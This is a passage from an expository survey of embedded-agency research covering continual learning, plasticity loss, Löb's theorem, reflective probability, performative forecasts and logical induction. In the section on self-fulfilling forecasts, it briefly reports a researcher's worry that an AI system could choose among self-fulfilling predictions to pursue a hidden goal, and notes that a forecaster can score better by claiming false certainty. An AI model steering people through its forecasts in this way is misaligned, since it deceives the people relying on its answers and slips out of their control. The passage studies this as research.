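If the one-number learner could store $U$ with perfect precision, it would never forget in this sense, because anyone who knew the new value and the latest observation could solve the update rule for the old value. Kumar and colleagues therefore add rounding noise, which in one case leaves the memory with about 2.9 bits of information about the past. Over most of the range, a larger step increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. The best step is smaller when the drift is slower. In this model, reducing how much information the memory can hold makes predictions worse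 but does not change the best step.

### Is the limit arbitrary?

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton coined the term *big world hypothesis* for the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that an agent must therefore keep updating its approximations. The warehouse example shows that this conclusion also depends on how the world changes.

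A common objection to models like the electricity example is that the designer chooses the limit. If the designer doubles the network's size, it can hold both seasons and stop learning. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the type of limit open, because the resource that runs out first varies with technology. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues object that such limits can be ad hoc, and that limits on information are hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. A fixed limit also rules out making the agent larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning.

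One answer is to let the agent change its own limits. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes agents that can improve their sensors, memory and computing power, with a penalty deducted from their reward for doing so. An agent then adds capacity until the penalty for more would outweigh the benefit, though the designer still has to set the penalties.

Another reply is that the designer doesn't have to impose a limit, because an agent embedded in its world has no room for a complete model of that world. Lewandowski and colleagues formalize this idea in a setting where every agent, whatever its size, is smaller than its world.

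### An agent made of cells

Their world is a computer that can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet suitable patterns of cells can carry out any computation.

An agent in this world is an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states, made of a finite set of the grid's cells. Some cells hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state. The same rule that updates the rest of the grid also updates the agent's internal state and produces its outputs.

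Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton can be equivalent to a standard agent, with a memory and a policy, in an environment it only partly observes. The equivalence holds when, over some fixed number of steps, nothing outside the automaton affects its internal cells except through its input cells. This recovers the separation between player and game within a single world. But the condition excludes much of what makes embedding difficult, such as a robot whose arm can knock over the cabinet that holds its processor.

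An automaton's number of internal cells limits its memory. With ten cells, it has at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, internal states, so if its input stays the same, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. More cells raise this limit, but no finite number removes it, and the grid is infinite. An automaton may also need several steps of the world for each step of its own, and it can't sense details much smaller than its input cells.

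This answers the objection that the existence of a limit is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the limit matters for a particular task. For example, an automaton that only has to keep one cell black on an otherwise empty grid may need very little memory and have nothing new to learn.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose an objective for which more capacity is always useful. An agent's *interactivity* is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past is known:

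$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Here $b$ is the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs, $T$ is how many steps ahead we look, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. An agent that always outputs zero scores almost nothing, because its future is simple. An agent that outputs 1,000 coin tosses also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help predict them. A high score requires behaviour that is complex in itself but predictable from experience.

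They prove that, up to constants, the highest achievable interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of the agent's capacity and its full capacity. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton generates all its behaviour, which is true if it observes only its own outputs, but inputs from outside could be far more complex than the automaton.

Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, a thesis they call speculative. A device that endlessly repeats the same random string of 1,000 digits poses a difficulty for this thesis. Its next 1,000 digits are complex but repeat the last 1,000, so it scores about 1,000 bits on interactivity without learning anything in the ordinary sense.

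No program can compute $K$ in general, so the learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. At each step, the algorithm compares a frozen copy of the predictor with a copy that keeps learning. If the squared errors over three steps are 4, 4 and 4 for the frozen copy and 4, 1 and 0 for the learning copy, the score is the difference between the totals, 12 − 5 = 7. The agent tries to choose actions that make this score large.

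An agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can learn its pattern, and then the frozen copy does as well as the one that keeps learning. But this objective rewards learning directly, so the result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as crossing a warehouse quickly, must learn forever.

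### Can neural networks keep learning?

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the objective on agents that observed only their own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was always linear. The policy was a network of up to four layers, and the algorithm looked ten actions ahead. Some policies were *deep linear* networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Others were nonlinear networks, which also replace negative values with zero between layers, as many practical networks do.

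The nonlinear policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear policy sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear rule could predict only for a short time. Extra width raised the linear policy's interactivity slightly, and extra depth raised it a lot.

This is limited evidence against nonlinear networks. To train the policy, the algorithm worked back through four layers at each of ten steps, effectively 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may explain part of the gap. A linear predictor may also suit a linear policy better.

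Other experiments have found the same kind of failure in more ordinary tasks. *Loss of plasticity* is a fault in how networks train, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting and from the implasticity that Kumar and colleagues analyse, which affects even an agent that makes perfect use of what it has stored.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary.

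All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. The largest model's learning speed score at first improved by more than 1.5%, because practice with other languages helped. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but the delay before decline grew more slowly than model size. This trend may not hold for today's far larger commercial models.

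Sudden changes may be part of the reason networks lose plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compares abrupt and gradual switches between tasks on four benchmarks, two with images and two with artificial text. Liu and Mou made the switches gradual by blending the old task into the new one, or by mixing examples of both in changing proportions. Networks kept their plasticity much longer when the change was gradual. Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves the best solution only slightly, so training can follow it, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck at a poor solution.

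Abrupt changes can't be the whole explanation, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found plasticity loss when the mixture of languages stayed the same. They measured several changes that accompany the loss, including growing weights and inactive units, but did not trace the loss to a single cause.

A common workaround is to retrain from scratch. Kumar and colleagues describe a price-prediction system that trains a new network every month on the previous twelve months of data. Each new network can learn normally, but the system throws away the computation that went into the old one, and it can't learn any pattern that takes more than a year to appear.

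## Why can a reasoner not fully predict or vouch for itself?

With more memory, the warehouse robot could keep more of what it learns. But no amount of memory or computing time would let it predict every world that can react to its predictions, or prove that everything it proves is true. Both limits come from self-reference. Self-reference is not always a problem, though. For example, a program can contain a complete description of itself.

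### A program can contain its own source code

A finite memory can't hold a part-by-part copy of itself alongside anything else, but a program can hold instructions for producing its own text. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints a copy of it. The instruction works because the same words appear once as a command and once as the text the command applies to. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A program built this way can also do other things with its code, such as count the characters or search for errors. Demski and Garrabrant use the technique to write an agent and a universe that refer to each other's code.

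Logicians do the same with sentences. Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that statements about numbers can also be statements about formulas. By the *diagonal lemma*, for any property the language can express, there is a sentence that is true exactly when it has that property. "This sentence has fewer than a million symbols" is a harmless example.

A program can have its own source code and still be unable to predict what it will do. If it starts by running that code to the end, it never finishes, because the run starts the same way. Other methods might work in many cases, but no method works in all of them.

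### An environment that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability that the next digit is a 1. At each step, its environment runs a copy of the predictor's code on the digits so far. The environment then outputs 1 if the copy gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half.

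For example, the predictor might add one to the number of ones it has seen and divide by the number of digits so far plus two. The first five steps are as follows.

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The digits alternate, so a better predictor could probably predict them. But an environment built against that predictor runs its code and outputs the digit it doesn't expect. If the predictor has seen 0101 and expects a 0, the next digit is a 1.

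The predictor gives each digit that appears a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per digit, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 digits. But if the predictor is computable, the environment is too, so some program predicts every digit correctly. A Bayesian learner that gave this program a prior weight of 1/1,024 would lose at most ten bits in total. A computable Bayesian learner must therefore give zero weight to the environment built against it.

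The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for reasoning from evidence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a conflict between two requirements for a universal predictor. The predictor should be computable and should converge to correct forecasts on every computable sequence, but no predictor can do both.

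Solomonoff's learner doesn't avoid the conflict, even though its class of lower semicomputable environments contains its own mixture. Sterkenburg explains that the mixture gives probabilities to whole sequences, but a forecast of the next digit is a ratio, the probability of the sequence with a 1 added divided by the probability of the sequence so far. A program can approach each of these probabilities from below, but their ratio may rise and fall as the approximations improve.

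Another diagonal argument shows that the forecasts can't be lower semicomputable. If they were, an environment could approximate them from below and search for a number of ones after which the estimated probability of another 1 rises above one half. The estimates never decrease, so the final forecast would be above one half too. The environment could then output that many ones, followed by a 0, and begin a new search. Every search would succeed, because a reliable predictor must eventually expect another 1 in a long enough run of ones. The sequence would be computable, but the predictor would be wrong about it infinitely often.

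Solomonoff's forecasts are limit-computable. If we allow all limit-computable predictors, Putnam's original argument applies again, with an environment computed using a device that determines which programs halt. Sterkenburg shows that the two arguments together rule out a universal predictor at every level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, the standard ranking of incomputable problems, and concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

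One reply is that Solomonoff's learner is still the best compromise, since it is reliable in every computable world and a program can at least approximate it. But anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the result is a computable predictor, so the diagonal argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run.

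Ordinary forecasting can still work. The hostile environment has to run the predictor before it acts, so it needs at least as much computing power as the predictor, whereas the weather doesn't run the predictor at all. But an embedded agent can create the problem for itself. A robot that predicts which aisle it will take and then deliberately takes the other will always be wrong, even if it has its own complete source code.

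No forecast is correct in the table because each one fully determines how the environment responds. If the environment could toss a coin when the predictor is undecided, a forecast of one half could be correct. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies this idea to a predictor that uses a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers at random when any definite answer would be false.

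### Löb's theorem

A reasoner may also want assurance that its conclusions are true. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about its own proofs. As Arbital's *Löb's theorem* explains, we would like it to prove, for every sentence $P$, that if $P$ is provable then $P$ is true. Mathematicians generally believe this about Peano arithmetic, but the system can't prove it for every $P$.

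The theorem began with a question about sentences that assert their own provability, which Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Martin Löb answered it three years later by proving that

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Here $\vdash$ means "the system proves", and $\Box P$ is the statement that $P$ is provable in the system. So the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only when it can prove $P$.

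The proof relies on three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists. First, if the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, the system can prove the first fact about itself. Third, it can prove that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable. Now suppose the system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".

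1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$".
2. If $L$ is provable, then so is "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". The statement "$L$ is provable" is provable as well, and together these two give a proof of $P$. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is provable".
3. Combining this with the starting assumption, the system proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$".
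4. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so the system has proved $L$. It therefore also proves "$L$ is provable".
5. From steps 3 and 4, the system proves $P$.

If $L$ used "true" instead of "provable", the same reasoning would prove any $P$ without a starting assumption, which would be a paradox. Because $L$ uses "provable", the reasoning needs that assumption, and the result is a theorem.

The theorem makes the system's assurances about its own proofs redundant, because the system can give them only for statements it can already prove. Peano arithmetic, for example, can prove "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" only because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. A discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* points out that "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If the system proved either statement, it would also prove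 that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem is compatible with Peano arithmetic being reliable. A stronger system can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but it can't do the same for itself. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that the theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The theorem becomes an obstacle when an agent wants a proof that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way.

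### A sentence about its own probability

A reasoner that assigns probabilities can describe its own beliefs much more fully than one that uses only truth and falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate for its own truth, because it could then express the liar paradox. One response is to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language. Another is to count some sentences as neither true nor false, but then many useful sentences about the language itself also lack a truth value. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a draft in which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a different approach. They showed that a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities if its statements about them don't have to be exact.

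Their probabilities must be *coherent*. This means that there is some way of weighting all the possible worlds that fit the language, such that the probability of each sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Contradictions get probability 0 and logical truths get probability 1. The probabilities must also satisfy a *reflection principle*, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$:

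$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

The $P$ inside the brackets is the language's symbol for its own probabilities, and the corner marks stand for the code number of $\varphi$. If the robot gives rain a probability of 0.7, for example, it must be certain that its probability for rain is between 0.69 and 0.71.

Let $G$ be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2". Suppose the robot gives $G$ a probability of 0.4. By the reflection principle, the robot is certain that its probability for $G$ is between 0.3 and 0.5. It is therefore certain that $G$ is true, so its probability for $G$ should be 1, not 0.4. If the robot instead gives $G$ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that its probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and therefore that $G$ is false, so its probability should be 0. The same argument excludes every number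 except 1/2.

At 1/2, the argument no longer works. The robot is certain that its probability for $G$ lies within any range around 1/2, however narrow, but every such range includes numbers both below and above 1/2. It can therefore give half its weight to worlds in which the symbol for its probability stands for a number below 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction, and half to worlds in which the number is not below 1/2. The probability of $G$ is then 1/2, as required. If we demanded exact self-knowledge, the robot would be certain that its probability was not below 1/2, so it would have to give $G$ a probability of 0, and the paradox would return.

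The reasoner gives up the ability to make exact statements about its own probabilities. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, considered this a small loss, since programmers already avoid testing whether two decimal numbers in a computer are exactly equal.

### Why such probabilities exist but no program can compute them

The four authors looked for a fixed point to show that one assignment can satisfy the reflection principle for every sentence at once. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* sketches their proof. It starts with any coherent assignment and lists every statement of the form "the probability of $\varphi$ is between $a$ and $b$" that is true of that assignment. It then takes the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list. An assignment that belongs to its own set is a fixed point, and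 it satisfies the reflection principle.

The sentence $G$ shows why we can expect a fixed point. If the first assignment gives $G$ a probability below 1/2, every assignment in its set gives $G$ a probability of 1. If the first gives more than 1/2, every assignment in its set gives 0. At exactly 1/2, assignments in the set can give $G$ any probability from 0 to 1. The graph therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2, and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal where input equals output. The hostile environment's graph has a gap instead of the vertical drop, so it never meets the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the idea to infinitely many sentences. It requires that any mixture of two assignments in a set is also in the set, and that the graph contains the limits of its points.

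The theorem gives no way to calculate the fixed point, and no program could calculate it. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable probability assignment is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. If a program could compute one, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one or its negation and always keeping the probability of the accepted list above zero. The program would then settle every question in arithmetic without contradiction, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but these are estimates that it keeps refining.

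Probability does not remove the limit on self-endorsement either. The reflection principle is true of the assignment, but a contradiction follows if the assignment gives probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent assignment satisfying the principle can give any positive probability to the combined claim that it is coherent and that a version of the principle holds from the inside. The assignment therefore cannot start with a small positive probability for this claim and become more confident later.

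### Predictions that make themselves true

The sentence $G$ has only one possible probability, but a sentence that supports itself can have several. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers sentences such as "This sentence is probably true". If "probably" means "with probability above 1/2", probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 all satisfy the reflection principle, and logic doesn't determine which one the sentence has.

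Public forecasts raise the same problem. Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will survive the year, and announcing a survival probability of $p$ makes the true probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the true probability it produces. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point*, and distinguishes it from the forecast with the best expected score. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.5 always receives a penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 1 raises the true probability to 0.8, so its expected penalty is only 0.2. Normally, the forecaster would minimize its expected penalty by being honest, but here it does better by claiming a false certainty.

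How a forecaster learns can affect the forecasts it ends up making. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that several learning methods, including repeated retraining on the outcomes of earlier forecasts, lead to fixed points or close to them, though there may be more than one fixed point.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the question to a debate among economists and philosophers about whether anyone can predict social events in public. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the public's reaction changes continuously with the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast in a square, the forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal. A continuous curve from one side of the square to the other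 must meet the diagonal at least once, but it can do so several times, so there may be several correct forecasts.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 would discourage everyone and therefore come true. An encouraging forecast of 0.9 would also come true. So would a forecast of 0.8, but it is unstable. If people react to a slightly higher or lower number, and then to the probability that results, the probability moves further from 0.8. The founder's question does not determine which number the system should report, so the system's choice helps shape her future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to pursue a hidden goal, such as making the world easier to predict.

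The system could instead answer a counterfactual question, such as how likely success would be if nobody read the forecast. That question usually has only one correct answer, so the system doesn't have to choose between forecasts. But Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world, since the founder does read the forecast.

### Reporting the smallest consistent set

Heitzig proposes that the system report a *credal set*, here a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and that a fixed rule determine the set. Requiring only that the probability resulting from the announcement lie inside the set would still leave the system to choose between sets, because {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test.

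The rule therefore considers everyone who might narrow the answer down. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the system announces the set $C$. The set must satisfy

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

The answer must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted some part of it and acted on that part. One such part is the empty set, which stands for no answer, so every solution includes the probability of success when the system gives no answer. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging $C$ never removes anything from the collection on the right. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operation has a smallest fixed point, which is the set the system reports. If the forecast has no effect on events, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

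In the start-up example, the probability is 0.4 if no answer is announced. Announcing 0.4 lowers it to about 0.31, and announcing both numbers lowers it to about 0.27. The process continues until the set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. The set never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because the starting value is below the tipping point of 0.8.

A second version of the rule starts with the no-answer value and all the self-fulfilling forecasts. It treats them evenly, but tells the founder only that her chances are between 0.10 and 0.90. In the example, uncertainty also unsettles her, and her chances after hearing this answer are about 0.41, almost the same as with no answer.

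Heitzig also considers requiring the answer to be an interval. Suppose that higher single forecasts never lower the chance of success, that people's reaction to them is continuous, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside those its members would produce if announced alone. The interval then runs from the no-answer value to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. With the same reactions to single forecasts, the founder would be told "0.1 to 0.4", although a forecast of 0.1 alone would also have come true.

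This rule removes the system's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts, but the answer can depend heavily on the no-answer probability it starts from. If that probability were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79, but at 0.81 it would run from 0.81 to 0.90, so a small estimation error could reverse the message. The system also has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this when it sees only the outcome that follows the answer it announces.

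The smallest consistent set exists even when no single forecast can come true. Suppose the predictor facing the hostile environment could announce a set of digits, and the environment still responded to every announcement with a definite digit. The smallest consistent set would be {0, 1}, which means only that the next digit will be a zero or a one.

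## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to logical facts it has not had time to check?

Much of what a bounded agent doesn't know about mathematics, or about its own programs, is unknown only because the agent hasn't had time to work it out, not because of self-reference. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Anyone with enough time can check it, but a reasoner may need a probability for it before it has had time to check.

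### Why probability theory requires every answer at once

Coherent probabilities are weights on possible worlds. A provable statement is true in all of them, so its probability is 1, however long its proof is. If an unchecked digit is in fact a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, and otherwise must give the claim a probability of 0. About 10% is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't checked, but it is incoherent in both cases.

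The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking explored one response, which is to relax the rules of probability until the reasoner has found the relevant proof. A statement must normally be at least as probable as anything that implies it, but a reasoner that hasn't noticed the implication could ignore this requirement. The reasoner could then assign the digit a probability of 10%, but it could also assign 90%, and the relaxed rules give no reason to prefer either.

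### A bookmaker with a faster computer

The usual defence of the rules of probability is the *Dutch book argument*, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed. Suppose a bettor gives rain a probability of 60% and also gives no rain 60%. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and pay $1 between them, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a bettor can avoid every Dutch book only by obeying the rules of probability.

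Now suppose she gives a 10% probability to the digit of pi being a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy tickets from her at 10 cents if it is a 7 and sell them to her if it isn't. She is certain to lose, because the digit is the same in every possible world. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that this makes the standard test far too strict. A bettor can pass it only if she already knows every logical fact.

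*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. The assumption makes sense for coin tosses, since a bookmaker who has peeked at the coin can win money from anyone. But the bookmaker who calculated the digit had no more information than the bettor and only spent longer on the calculation. Logical facts don't divide neatly into the known and the unknown, because some are harder to work out than others. The remedy is to limit how much the bookmaker can compute and to require only that the bettor's beliefs be hard to exploit.

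### Earlier attempts

No program can compute probabilities that are fully consistent with arithmetic, so a computable reasoner can at best become consistent in the limit. This requirement is weak on its own, because a reasoner could give two contradictory claims a probability of 100% each until it found a proof, and still become consistent in the limit. In 2012, Demski published an algorithm whose probabilities become consistent in the limit, but it is harder to assign reasonable probabilities before finding proofs.

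*Inductive coherence*, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed in 2016, goes part of the way. It has three conditions, each of which refers to the probability of the $n$th sentence in a list at the reasoner's $n$th step:

- The probability of a contradiction must approach zero.
- If each sentence in an easily generated list provably implies the next, the probabilities along the list must converge.
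- If exactly one sentence in each of a list of triplets is provably true, the three probabilities must add up to a number that approaches 1.

These conditions make a reasoner respect logical relationships early. But none of them refers to how often similar sentences turn out to be true, which is the basis for the 10% answer.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that researchers have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. No method can have all of them. For example, the logician Haim Gaifman wanted belief in a general law to approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances, but no computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory to have just two of the properties, being computable and hard to exploit, and then proved that ten more follow, including versions of all three conditions for inductive coherence.

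### Proofs, prices and traders

The theory starts with a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences day by day. By day $n$, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A "day" is a step of the calculation, and the reasoner can use more computing time on each day than on the one before.

Each day, the reasoner also gives every sentence a price between zero and one dollar. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices.

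A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. The strategy is a formula that turns prices into orders, such as "buy one share in $A$ for every cent that $B$ costs more than $A$".

A trader can profit without an opinion about whether any particular sentence is true. If $A$ costs 40 cents and "not $A$" costs 50 cents, it can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of a dollar, whatever $A$ is about. A trader can therefore contribute one small piece of logical knowledge and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from the standard practice of averaging expert forecasts, in which every expert has to predict the world.

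The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would balance their orders. If their orders must shrink gradually as the price nears 50 cents, there is a price near that point at which they neither buy nor sell. In effect, the traders can see prices only to finite precision.

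### What counts as exploitation

Many shares will never pay out, because the theory can neither prove nor disprove the sentences they are about. The definition of exploitation therefore uses *plausible worlds*. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it follows the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and assigns true to everything proved so far. It may contain an undiscovered contradiction, since a bounded reasoner can't find them all.

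Let $T_i[\varphi]$ be the number of shares in sentence $\varphi$ that a trader buys on day $i$ (negative if it sells), and let $P_i(\varphi)$ be the price. Let $W(\varphi)$ be 1 if $\varphi$ is true in world $W$ and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth on day $n$ according to $W$ is

$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \leq n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i[\varphi]\,\big(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big)$$

The trader *exploits* the market if $V_n(W)$, over all days $n$ and all worlds $W$ plausible on day $n$, is bounded below but not above. Such a trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

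Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader never risks more than 10 dollars. After that, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. It is 60 dollars ahead by day 120, and its gains keep growing without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares in $A$ at 20 cents and ten in $B$ at 30 cents, for a total of five dollars. If the deductive process then proves "$A$ or $B$", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars, even if neither $A$ nor $B$ is provable.

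The lower bound excludes gamblers who double their stake after every loss, because they may expect to win eventually but could lose any amount first.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices for any deductive process. It combines all efficient traders into one "trading firm", then chooses prices from which the firm can't profit.

The algorithm first lists the traders by pairing every program with every time limit that is polynomial in $n$. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader is on this list.

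In the second step, the algorithm copies each trader and gives the copies budgets of one dollar, two dollars, and so on. It scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world, so a copy that has lost most of its money can make only small trades. A trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, and any copy whose budget exceeds that limit can trade exactly as the original does.

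In the third step, the firm adds up all the orders, multiplying those of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$. These weights limit the firm's total loss:

$$\sum_{k \geq 1} \sum_{b \geq 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

The firm can therefore never lose more than two dollars. If any copy makes unlimited profits, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most two dollars on the other copies, so its profits are unlimited too. To prevent any copy from making unlimited profits, the algorithm only has to prevent the firm from doing so.

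Finally, the algorithm takes the firm's strategy as input and sets the day's prices. Suppose only two traders trade a sentence with price $p$. After weighting, one orders $0.5 \times (0.8 - p)$ shares and the other orders $0.25 \times (0.2 - p)$. At 50 cents, their orders add up to 0.075 shares, so the price is too low. At 60 cents, one buys 0.1 shares and the other sells 0.1, so their orders cancel and the firm can't profit.

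To price many sentences at once, the proof uses a rule that adds the firm's net order for each sentence to that sentence's price, while keeping every price between zero and one dollar. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At these prices, the firm buys a sentence only if it costs a dollar and sells one only if its price is zero, so neither trade can make money in any world.

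The exact fixed point might involve numbers that a program can't write down, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list of prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm therefore gains at most one dollar over all days, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

Here the reasoner runs the traders and then responds, whereas the hostile environment runs the reasoner first. To have this advantage, the reasoner needs more computing power than any of the traders it resists.

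### A far digit of pi

Let sentence $n$ be the claim that the $10^n$th digit of pi is a 7. Each sentence is easy to write down, but the number of digits to calculate grows tenfold from one sentence to the next. The deductive process will eventually settle every sentence, but with a growing delay.

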